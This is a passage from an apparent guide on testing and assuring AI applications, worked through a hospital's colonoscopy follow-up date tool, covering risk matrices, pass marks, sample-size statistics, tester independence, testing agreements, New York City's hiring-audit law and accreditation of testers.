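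The endoscopy clinic could be overloaded even if the tool gets every examination date right. Suppose doctors used to give some patients a date five years away when the guideline called for three, and the tool now corrects this for 60 patients a week. The clinic's workload stays the same for three years. Then those 60 patients a week start to arrive, while patients given five-year dates before the hospital adopted the tool are still coming in. If everyone attends, the clinic has 60 extra examinations a week for two years, or 6,240, not counting any later repeat visits. At ten examinations a session, it needs six more sessions a week.

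If nobody adds those sessions, the waiting list will grow, and some people on it will have symptoms that need prompt investigation. A test of the tool's accuracy would miss this because it would count all 60 dates as successes. But the bookings appear in the system as soon as the hospital sends the letters, so the clinic's manager could see the increase almost three years ahead. The hospital only has to show the manager the bookings and give somebody the job of responding.

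### Many hospitals depending on the same model

Even a hospital that completed its map perfectly would miss some effects. Suppose 40 hospitals each use the same tool for 1,000 reports a week, and it gets 4% of dates wrong, as the vendor's own test suggested. Each hospital then has about 40 wrong dates in a normal week. An update to the underlying model adds five more a week. If errors occur independently, a single hospital's total would commonly rise or fall by about six by chance alone, so even a hospital that checked every date could easily miss the change. Across all 40 hospitals, the update adds 200 wrong dates to the usual 1,600, while chance would typically change the total by only about 40, so anyone who could see the combined figures would have good reason to investigate.

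Shared dependence also weakens the usual safeguards. A patient who doubts the date and asks a second hospital may get the same wrong answer from the same model. If the model company has an outage, clinicians at all 40 hospitals must work out dates by hand on the same morning. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues warn that reliance on a few providers can turn a single failure into an industry-wide crisis. In *AI Supply Chains* (2025), they found that a base-model provider's design choices affect products that other companies make by training the model further. Buying from a different vendor may therefore not remove the dependence.

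The vendor is best placed to combine the hospitals' figures, but it has a commercial reason to keep bad results quiet. A medical-device regulator could do it from incident reports, if hospitals recognise and report the incidents. Hospitals that buy together could agree to share their errors, and would have a better chance of getting contract terms that one hospital couldn't negotiate alone.

Other effects are too widely spread for any of these bodies to measure. Thomas and colleagues observe that the environmental impact of training a single model can look insignificant even when the total for all models does not. They recommend public monitoring and point to the European Environment Agency, which supplies independent information that citizens could not gather themselves. A health ministry could similarly monitor how many hospitals depend on the same model by asking each hospital which underlying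 model each of its tools uses, though hospitals could answer only if their vendors had told them.

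## Ranking the risks, setting pass marks and sizing the tests

The hospital's register lists five ways the colonoscopy tool could harm patients, and its supply-chain map suggests several more. Specialists have limited time to check the tool's dates, so the hospital has to decide which harms to test first, how many failures to accept, and how many reports it must test to trust the result.

### Rating severity and likelihood

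The last phase of MITRE's interview, PRIORITIZE, helps rank the risks. A customer with ten or more concerns picks the six or so that worry them most. For each one, the interviewers ask for the worst credible impact of leaving it unaddressed. The customer rates how severe that impact would be and how often it would happen, choosing one of two scales for likelihood.

| Rating | Severity | Likelihood per year | Likelihood per use |
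|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Multiple severe or catastrophic impacts | More than 100 times | Once per use |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | 10 to 100 times | Up to once in 10 uses |
| Moderate | Serious | 1 to 10 times | Once in 10 to 100 uses |
| Low | Limited | Less than once a year, but more than once in 10 years | Once in 100 to 1,000 uses |
| Very Low | Negligible | Less than once in 10 years | Less than once in 1,000 uses |

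The interviewers look up the two ratings in a risk matrix, a grid that gives an overall level of risk for each combination. In the NIST matrix that Ward and colleagues use, Very High severity and Low likelihood make a Moderate risk. The customer then says what level would be acceptable. The protocol's suggested order starts with the concerns whose risk exceeds that level by the most, but the customer can reorder the list and explain why. If the system isn't in use yet, the customer repeats the ratings while imagining it in regular use.

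The two likelihood scales can give very different ratings for a busy application. Suppose four of the 80 wrong dates in the vendor's test were years too late. That is one report in 500, which rates Low on the per-use scale. But the hospital handles 52,000 reports a year, so it would send out about 104 such dates, which rates Very High on the per-year scale. If the hospital rates the severity Very High, the overall risk is Moderate using the per-use scale and Very High using the per-year scale.

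Ward and colleagues acknowledge that ratings from different scales are not comparable, though they expect both scales to rank concerns similarly. But the customer must also judge whether each risk is acceptable, and a manager who sees "Moderate" might unknowingly accept two late dates a week. The per-year scale is safer for this hospital because it shows the total harm.

IMDA lists factors to consider when making these ratings. Severity is higher if the application works in a high-stakes field, affects vulnerable people, faces the public or connects to other systems. Likelihood is higher if people don't meaningfully check the output or there is too much of it to check, if users can enter anything they like, or if the task is complex. Fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular purpose) also raises the likelihood, because it can erode the model's safeguards. Test results for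 the underlying model provide some evidence too.

Most of these factors suggest high ratings for the colonoscopy tool. It affects patients' health and feeds the booking system, some reports are free text, and the clinician has 36 seconds to check each date. Only staff use the tool, which suggests a lower rating because IMDA expects faults in internal applications to spread less widely. That would be a poor reason to lower the rating here, because patients bear the harm.

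### Weaknesses of risk matrices

Risk matrices are popular but can rank risks badly. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analysed their mathematical properties and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%.

One reason is that very different risks can get the same rating. On MITRE's per-use scale, Very Low covers both a fault that occurs once in 1,001 reports and one that occurs once in a million. At this hospital, the first would happen about 52 times a year and the second once in 19 years.

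A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the hospital gives the same severity rating to dates that are three years late and dates that are eight years late. If the three-year delays occur once in 95 reports and the eight-year delays once in 105, their likelihood ratings are Moderate and Low. The matrix then ranks the three-year delays higher, although the eight-year delays are almost as common and do far more damage. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a matrix from an American military standard that misranks two fuel leaks in a similar way.

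Cox warns that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when more severe hazards are also rarer, leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. The hospital's register may well fit this pattern, since dates years too late are probably rarer than dates a little too early.

People can misread a matrix even when its ratings are sensible. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments on hypothetical flood risks with 2,699 participants, who did not always understand a matrix better than a short paragraph of text. Each likelihood band covered chances about five times greater than the one below, and people understood this better when the bands were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. MITRE's labels, such as "Low" and "Moderate", don't show that the jumps between its bands are even bigger. The first experiment recruited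 from the British public, so risk managers might do better, although many people who fill in a matrix at work do so only occasionally.

The hospital can still use the matrix to start a discussion, if it writes the estimated number of patients affected each year beside every rating. But it should test for any harm that could seriously injure a patient, however low its overall rating, because the likelihood is mostly guesswork before testing.

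### Hard gates and comparative pass marks

The hospital then needs a pass mark for each harm it tests. The strictest is a hard gate, where a single failure blocks release. The developer fixes each failure and tests again until there are none. IMDA recommends hard gates for severe or irreversible harm, such as illegal content or dangerous responses about self-harm. It points out that an application that passes can still fail in unusual cases, since a perfect score shows only that the developer has dealt with the known problems in the test.

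For harms where occasional failures are tolerable, IMDA suggests comparing the application with something else. If it takes over a job from people, it should do it at least as well as they did. This standard suits the colonoscopy tool, but the hospital can't apply it unless someone measures how often the doctors got dates wrong.

The hospital can compare a new version of the tool with the previous one, but this works badly if the previous version was poor. Each version could also be worse than the last by too little for any single test to detect. Comparing the tool with its base model, the language model inside it, shows whether the developer has weakened the model's safeguards. This is useful for testing for harmful content but of little use for checking examination dates. The hospital could also compare the tool with competing products, but vendors seldom publish comparable scores, and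 existing leaderboards mostly rank models rather than the applications built on them.

If none of these comparisons is available, IMDA suggests running a quick test on a small sample and basing the pass mark on the result. The hospital should then leave those cases out of the main test, because it used their results to set the mark.

Litmus, a testing service that Singapore's Government Technology Agency built for public bodies (unrelated to IBM's LITMUS), uses a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. Its 1,600 prompts are designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers, so a chatbot tested on all of them could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. IMDA defends the default as realistic, since most users don't attack a chatbot and no chatbot can resist every attack. Agencies can change the pass mark, and even a single failure on a high-stakes matter, such as harmful specialist advice,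 requires investigation whatever the overall score. Because the prompts are deliberately provocative, a 5% failure rate on them doesn't mean that 5% of ordinary conversations would go wrong, and the hospital shouldn't use the 95% pass mark for a test on ordinary colonoscopy reports.

### When a pass mark can change

IMDA advises organisations to set pass marks before testing so that nobody can move them to fit the results. Test results can still justify a change. If the tool scores 99% but its failures in the other 1% of cases are dangerous, the hospital should tighten the pass mark. IMDA also allows an organisation to relax a pass mark if the failures do little harm or another safeguard deals with them, provided it has evidence and documents the change.

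Relaxing a pass mark needs more care, since the people proposing the change are likely to be those who want to release the tool. The colonoscopy team might argue that clinicians will catch the wrong dates. The hospital should accept this only if a test shows that clinicians do catch them. It can also require approval from someone outside the project and keep the original mark and result on file.

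### What a test without failures proves

Even if the tool handles every report in a test correctly, its true failure rate could still be above zero, and how high it could plausibly be depends on the size of the test. If the tool fails on a fraction p of reports, the chance that it gets n independent reports right is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true failure rate were above this bound, the tool would have less than a one in 20 chance of getting through a test of this size without a failure.

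| Reports tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per 1,000 reports at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1 |

Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answers. The calculation assumes that the test reports are representative of those the tool will receive, so it would be of little use if every test report came from the main site.

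IMDA suggests a minimum of 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. If an application passes all 50 prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as about one in 17. IMDA advises adding more unusual cases when the risk is higher, so its minimum suits a first look or a minor harm but is too small to show that a serious failure is rare. According to the AI Verify Foundation, most testers in Singapore's pilot used a few hundred cases. If none of those cases failed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

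Well-known safety tests have the same limitation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. It would have a 59% chance of getting through AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure.

The AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot contains an error about sample sizes that IMDA repeats in the Starter Kit. In a guest article, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote that catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests is 1 − 0.9999^n, which reaches 99.99% only after about 92,100 tests. With 10,000 tests, the chance is about 63%. The correct figure strengthens Mohiuddin's argument that testing huge numbers of untargeted prompts is impractical.

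A test without failures also can't show which of two good versions is better. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, so the tester can't tell whether fine-tuning made failures rarer. Its method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's output scores, so that failures become common enough to measure, then works back to the real rate. The hospital could not do this without access to the inner workings of the vendor's model.

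The hospital could, however, look for failures where they are most likely, by adding more reports that describe several growths. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures cluster. When a small OpenAI model answered variations of one school mathematics problem, about 82% of its failures were associated with one particular number in the question.

The hospital would then have to adjust the overall score. Suppose these reports make up half the test but only a fifth of normal work, and the tool fails on 8% of them and 1% of the rest. The tool would fail on 4.5% of reports in the test but 2.4% in normal use.

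### What a score of 96% proves

Most tests find some failures. Suppose the hospital tests the tool on 200 reports and it gets 192 right. Its score of 96% is above a pass mark of 95%, but its true accuracy could be below 95%, because another 200 reports would probably give a slightly different score.

The Wilson interval estimates the range of true rates reasonably consistent with a result. For a score p from n tests, its midpoint is (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n), and it extends z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) on either side, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 192 correct out of 200, the midpoint is 95.1% and the interval runs from about 92.3% to 98.0%, so the result does not establish that the tool is right at least 95% of the time.

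Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this interval, or a Bayesian equivalent, for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. The more common method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which works well only for large samples. In simulations with 100 questions, this method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a small test has no failures, the method gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain.

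Anyone setting a pass mark of 95% should therefore specify whether it applies to the score or to the lower end of the interval. If it applies to the score, a tool that gets 93% of dates right would pass a 200-report test about one time in six. If it applies to the lower end, the tool needs 197 correct dates out of 200, or a score of 96% on about 1,825 reports. The vendor's 1,920 correct dates out of 2,000 would just meet this stricter standard, but that result covers only the vendor's own hospitals and uses the vendor's definition of a correct date.

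These calculations also assume that every output is marked correctly, so if the hospital uses an automated grader, it will have to check the grader's marking separately.

### Why repeated and similar tests add less

If the hospital runs the same report through the tool ten times, the ten results are not independent evidence. Test scores vary partly because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and partly because some questions are harder than others. Repeated runs average out only the first kind of variation.

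*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the effect of repeating each question in a test whose questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score, a measure of its uncertainty, by a third. Asking it six times reduces the variance by five-ninths, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

The benefit is often smaller. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured how closely repeated results on the same coding question agreed and found values from 0.59 to 0.95, where 1 means the extra runs add nothing. If the hospital ran 50 reports ten times each and found agreement in this range, the 500 results would provide as much information as 52 to 79 independent ones.

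Near-identical prompts cause the same problem. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, measured it on MGSM, a test that asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. The true margin of error was almost twice the one calculated by treating the 2,500 questions as independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times as large. If the hospital made 300 test reports by changing the patient's name and age in 50 originals, it might have the equivalent of only 50 independent tests. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be 5.8%, not 1.0%.

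Repeats are still worth running on some reports because they reveal dates that change from one run to the next, which a single run could miss by chance. They also help when comparing versions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually adds more uncertainty to the comparison than the choice of questions does.

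If results vary a lot, IMDA suggests lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller warns against doing this just to get steadier test scores, because it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the result. The hospital should test the tool at the temperature it will use with patients. Even if the tool's answers are steadier, it may be making the same mistake every time.

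### Pass marks for late and early dates

The hospital sets its first two pass marks for the first two harms in its register, dates that are too late and dates that are too early. Both marks apply to the date the tool recommends before a clinician sees it, because the hospital can't yet rely on the clinician's sign-off. The test will use 1,200 past reports, each from a different patient, with 600 chosen at random from each site. Specialists will work out the correct date for every report, which will take one reader 60 hours at three minutes per report.

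| Harm | What counts as a failure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The next examination comes too late | The tool's date is more than a year after the specialists' date | Hard gate: no failures in 600 reports at either site |
| The next examination comes too early | The tool's date is more than a year before the specialists' date | Comparative: the tool's failure rate exceeds the doctors' by no more than one percentage point, even at the top of the 95% interval |

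Passing the hard gate would put the upper bound for late dates at 0.5% at each site, or about five patients a week in total. In an earlier review of 1,000 past reports, the hospital found 15 late dates from its doctors, or the equivalent of 15 patients a week. Lowering the upper bound to one patient a week would take 2,995 reports from each site without a failure, and about 300 hours of reading. The hospital decides that 0.5% is low enough for release and plans to gather more evidence afterwards.

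Even a good tool may fail its first attempt. A tool that gave one late date in every 1,000 reports would have about a 70% chance of at least one failure in the 1,200. The hospital would then find the cause, have the vendor fix it and test again with new reports, because the old ones would show only that the vendor had fixed the known failures. But repeated attempts give a bad tool more chances to pass by luck. A tool that gives late dates for 0.5% of one site's reports has a 5% chance of getting through 600 of them without a failure, but about a 14% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The hospital therefore decides in advance to allow only two attempts and to report both.

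Early dates are less dangerous, so the hospital compares the tool with its doctors, whose original dates are still on file. Suppose the doctors' dates were too early in 72 of the 1,200 reports and the tool's in 64. Both were too early in 24 reports, which leaves 48 where only the doctor's date was too early and 40 where only the tool's was. The tool's failure rate is 0.7 percentage points lower. Miller recommends analysing such results report by report, so that reports both found hard don't add to the uncertainty. The margin of error then depends on the 88 reports where only one of them failed, and is 1.96 × √88 / 1,200, or about 1.5 percentage points. The tool's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2 points lower than the doctors' to 0.9 points higher, so it passes.

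If the hospital had treated the two sets of dates as separate samples, the upper end would have been 1.2 points higher and the tool would have failed. The smaller clinic supplies half the sample but fewer than half of the patients, so the hospital also calculates the difference at each site, in case a good result at one hides a bad result at the other.

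## Choosing an independent tester and securing access

The hospital has its pass marks and now needs someone to run the test. The vendor has offered to do it for free, the hospital's own data team could do it, and an outside firm has quoted a fee. All three could use the same 1,200 reports and calculations, but they differ in what they would lose from a bad result and how much they know about the tool.

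### What makes a tester independent

An outside firm can still have reasons to want the tool to pass. If the vendor pays, the firm may hope to be hired to test the next version. If the hospital pays, that reason disappears, but a hospital manager who has promised shorter waiting lists may still want the tool to pass. It helps to agree a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and to have someone outside the project, such as the head of patient safety, appoint the firm.

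Whoever chooses the scope of a test can influence the result without changing any scores. If the vendor limited the test to templated reports from the main site, an honest tester could pass a tool that fails at the smaller clinic. The hospital should therefore use its harm register and pass marks to set the scope, and the tester should be free to add to it.

Control over publication matters just as much. Suppose the tool gives late dates for 0.5% of reports, and the vendor hires five firms that each test it on 600 different reports. Each firm has about a 5% chance of finding no late dates, so the chance that at least one of them finds none is about 22%. The vendor could show the hospital only that firm's report. The hospital should ask for a list of every outside test of the current version, including unfinished ones.

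A tester might also sell other services to the organisation it tests. The most detailed rules on such conflicts of interest apply to the bodies that certify AI management systems, under ISO/IEC 42006 and the more general standard it builds on. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". If an auditor or a related company has advised a client, the recognised remedy is to wait at least two years. The certifier must also show that its sources of income don't compromise its impartiality.

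The hospital can copy these rules into its contract with a tester, although they weren't written for firms that test applications. The rules also offer a compromise on whether assessors should help repair what they assess. A certifier may point out where something could be improved but may not recommend specific solutions. The hospital's tester could likewise report that the tool overlooks growths mentioned in dictated reports, supply examples, and leave the repair to the vendor.

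Free testing can also create a conflict of interest, because a firm that hopes to win a contract has a reason to be lenient. The organisers of Singapore's sandbox, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, say that testers may seek commercial benefits, particularly if they have already tested for free. The published criteria for testers cover technical expertise and don't mention other business with the deployer. This makes sense for a programme meant to help a market grow, and there is no evidence that it has distorted any results.

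### What independence costs

An outside firm has to learn things the hospital's staff already know, such as which doctors dictate their reports and what their abbreviations mean. It also has to ask for access. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists what an assessor may need access to: the system's requirements, its inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, records of how people monitor and change it, and documents about its governance.

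Companies often refuse to give assessors some of this access or information. They may want to protect trade secrets, may prioritise delivering the product, or may not recognise its risks. If nobody has specified what the assessor needs, they may also worry about sharing too much and weakening their security. Some have never stored the information in a form they could share.

The hospital can reduce these objections by asking only for the access needed to test its claims. To count wrong dates, the tester needs to submit reports and see the dates the system returns. To find out why a date is wrong, it also needs the list of findings that the language model extracted from the report. It doesn't need the model's parameters. When a tester does need sensitive material, it can sometimes work inside a secure environment that the owner controls. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit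 OpenMined have piloted one for evaluating AI.

The three kinds of assessment suit different situations.

| Who tests | Main strength | Main weakness | Enough when |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party: the vendor tests its own tool | Full access, and able to test every version | Loses sales if the tool fails | Errors are minor and easy to reverse, or the test is a routine check between independent ones |
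| Second party: the hospital tests the vendor's tool | Knows its own reports and patients | May lack testing skills, and may already want the tool | The hospital has the skills, errors do limited harm, and nobody else has to rely on the result |
| Third party: an outside firm tests the tool | Has the least to gain from a pass, if its other business is clean | Knows least about the setting, and needs others to grant access | Errors could do severe harm, or patients, regulators or other hospitals have to rely on the result |

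If the hospital had built the tool itself, its own test would be first-party.

A missed growth can kill, and patients cannot check the tool themselves, so the hospital chooses the outside firm. It still needs its own specialists to work out the correct dates and the vendor's error records to help the firm decide where to look.

### How outside testing went in Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot provides the best record of what this kind of testing involves. It tested live or nearly live applications, not only the models inside them, and the organisation testing an application could not be one that had built or deployed it. Under that rule, neither the vendor nor the hospital could have tested the colonoscopy tool.

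The AI Verify Foundation reports that many of the tests took the deployer's and tester's staff a combined 50–100 hours of work over two to four weeks. A few took hundreds of hours. Participants spent so much of this time deciding what to test and how that they had little left for running the tests, so most tests were small. The hospital should expect to need more time, because its specialists will spend 60 hours just reading the 1,200 reports.

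The most common obstacle, in 13 of the 17 cases, was finding or creating realistic test data that covered unusual situations and attacks. Changi General Hospital had old records for individual patients, but people still had to re-annotate some of the material before using it for automated testing.

In five cases, testers had problems with the application's programming interface (API), through which their software sends it inputs, or with its speed. In another five, confidentiality, privacy or security limited access to data, the application's instructions and even the application itself. In four cases the testers could not trace the steps between input and output, and in four they needed more of the experts' time. In three, the application gave different answers to the same input, which made results hard to repeat.

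Ten testers used their own testing platforms, which were hard to install inside a deployer's network in a few weeks. Some testers could work from outside, through an API or with anonymised data that the deployer exported. At least two deployers let the tester into a staging environment, a copy of the application separate from the live one.

The organisers never saw the test results, so the pilot cannot show how well the applications performed or whether the outside testers found faults that the deployers' own staff had missed. The sandbox has kept this rule, and results stay with the deployer and the tester unless one of them asks to share them and the other parties agree. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to volunteer, but the public has only 17 descriptions of tests, without scores.

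### What to settle in a testing agreement

The hospital can deal with most of these obstacles in a written agreement before the test begins. The hospital, the tester and the vendor should all sign it, because the vendor controls much of the access and a contract between the other two would not bind it. The agreement might read as follows.

| Subject | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Version | The tester records the version of the tool, the language model, the coded guideline and the settings. If any of them changes during the test, the test starts again |
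| Environment | The vendor provides a separate copy of the tool with the settings the hospital will use. The copy cannot send letters to patients |
| Data | The tester draws 600 past reports at random from each site, and the hospital removes the patients' names. The vendor does not see the reports before the test |
| Logs | For every report, the vendor supplies the findings the model extracted, the rule the tool applied and the date it recommended |
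| Expert time | The hospital releases its specialists for 60 hours per attempt, plus 20 hours to settle disagreements |
| Retesting | The vendor may have two attempts, the second with new reports. The tester reports both |
| Disclosure | The hospital and the vendor receive the full report on the same day. The vendor has ten working days to correct factual errors but cannot change the conclusions. The hospital may show the report to regulators and other hospitals |
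| Inadequate access | The tester may state what it asked for, what it did not receive and which conclusions this weakens. Neither of the other parties can remove the statement |

The vendor may reasonably want to keep some details private, such as instructions for attacking the tool. The agreement can let the tester omit these details from the version of the report other hospitals see, as long as that version still mentions the weakness.

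The clause on inadequate access protects everyone who reads the report. If the vendor withholds the logs, the clause lets the tester report how many dates were wrong while stating that it couldn't trace the causes. The hospital can then place less confidence in the vendor's repairs. Without the clause, the tester would have to abandon the job or hand over a report that looks complete.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

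A government can also require independent testing by law. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

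The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 25% of men and 20% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. Using the tool may still be illegal under other laws.

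*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) studied what employers had published a few months after the law took effect. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit report and 12 a notice.

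The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates and from leading providers of internships, so it is weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count, by Groves and colleagues, that also found few published audits, only 19 in the law's first six months.

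These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without an audit report is breaking the law.

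DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. If one employer bases 50% of each candidate's score on the tool, 30% on an interview and 20% on a written test, the law applies. If a second employer gives the same tool and the interview 40% each, the tool doesn't outweigh the interview, so that employer may need no audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

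Other features of the law made it easy to avoid scrutiny. It places no duties on the vendors that build most of the tools, and the city keeps no central register of audits. An employer could leave a bad audit unpublished, and an outsider would be unlikely to find out. Publishing it might be riskier, because the figures could support a discrimination claim. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues could not tell whether the tools were fair or employers with worse results had left theirs unpublished.

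The law did require independence: according to Wright and colleagues, the auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A testing agreement like the hospital's would have to settle all of this.

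In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and the data auditors used. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells such audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

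All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison gives no evidence about employers that had not. The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and complaints were rare. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The Comptroller also found that the department could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did, although Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no such power.

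The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but this is weak reassurance because most complaints may not have reached it. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

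The hospital's managers could likewise avoid testing if each department decided for itself whether its tools were risky enough to need an outside tester. The hospital should give that decision to someone who doesn't run the project, and keep a central list of every AI tool that records which ones it has exempted from outside testing and why.

### Accrediting the testers

The hospital also needs to know whether the outside firm is competent. In many industries, buyers look for accreditation, confirmation from a recognised body that an organisation can test, inspect or certify competently and impartially. For AI, accreditation has so far developed mainly around management systems.

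ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules on conflicts of interest and requires certifiers' audit teams to understand AI and the technical field they are auditing. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, reported in 2025 that seven certifiers were close to completing its pilot and 12 more were applying. The standards company BSI was the first to receive UKAS accreditation, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). By March 2026 it also had accreditation from American and Dutch bodies (BSI, 2026).

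Individuals can now obtain accredited certificates too. PECB (2026), a training and certification company, announced that UKAS had accredited it in August 2026 to certify people who implement and audit AI management systems. None of these schemes shows that a firm can measure how often a colonoscopy tool gets dates wrong.

The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of outside assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. In its 2025 roadmap, it chose to start with the professionals. In June 2026 it launched a consortium to prepare for this, led by BCS, the professional body for computing, with UKAS and BSI as members. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* says the group has an initial one-year term to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information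 that assessors need. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says professional certification is likely to start with AI auditing.

Advocates of early accreditation argue that buyers cannot tell good assessors from bad ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc. According to a World Privacy Forum report cited in the UK roadmap, up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Participants in Singapore's pilot asked for an accreditation scheme and for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result. Some of these advocates have a commercial interest. Resaro, one of the pilot's testers, called for formal accreditation of vendors and their methods. BSI, which sells certification, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, according to *BSI first to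 gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*.

The UK government argues for waiting because there are still few standards to accredit firms against. Certifying a method now could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and could make the method harder to improve. It could also keep out small firms. Under an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many companies have opted out because of the cost.

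Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, has spent 2026 working on what assurance needs to mature. It presented two papers at a February session, one on building national assurance systems and one on the gap between richer and poorer countries, according to Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026). A Partnership on AI staff member called for professional accreditation and for stricter assurance where the stakes are higher, with links to insurance.

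The organisation is also publishing a series of reports with Resaro, one of them on standards for assurance providers. TechTouchAsia's *Resaro, Partnership on AI further AI quality assurance discussion at ATxSummit* describes the fourth, which argues that buyers have nothing like the crash-test ratings that help people choose a car. The obstacles it identifies include the cost of tests designed for a single use and differences between uses in what counts as good enough. It proposes rating each quality of an application on a five-level scale, and Resaro would benefit if buyers adopted this approach.

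The case for waiting is much stronger for test methods than for testers' conduct. Experts may disagree for years about how to score a medical summary, but an accreditation body could already check whether a tester has advised the vendor, keeps proper records and reports failed attempts. ISO/IEC 42006 has conflict-of-interest rules for certifiers. The UK's code of ethics may help, but it will be voluntary, and an ethical auditor may still work for a firm that depends on the vendor's fees.

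Until a suitable scheme exists, the hospital has to vet the firm itself. It can ask the firm to declare all its business with the vendor and to share a past report, with the names removed, on an application that failed. It can also give the firm 30 old colonoscopy reports with recommended dates, including some dates the specialists know are wrong, and see how many of the errors the firm finds.

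## Designing and running the tests

The outside firm now has a signed agreement, 1,200 past colonoscopy reports and two pass marks, but it still has to decide how to run the test. The AI Verify Foundation divides test design into four choices: the risk, the metric that measures it, the input data, and the grader that scores the application's output. It helps to make them in that order, because a firm that starts with its preferred automated grader may end up measuring whatever that grader can score rather than the risk it set out to test.

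### From a risk to a metric

For the colonoscopy tool, the harm register and the pass marks have already settled the first two choices.

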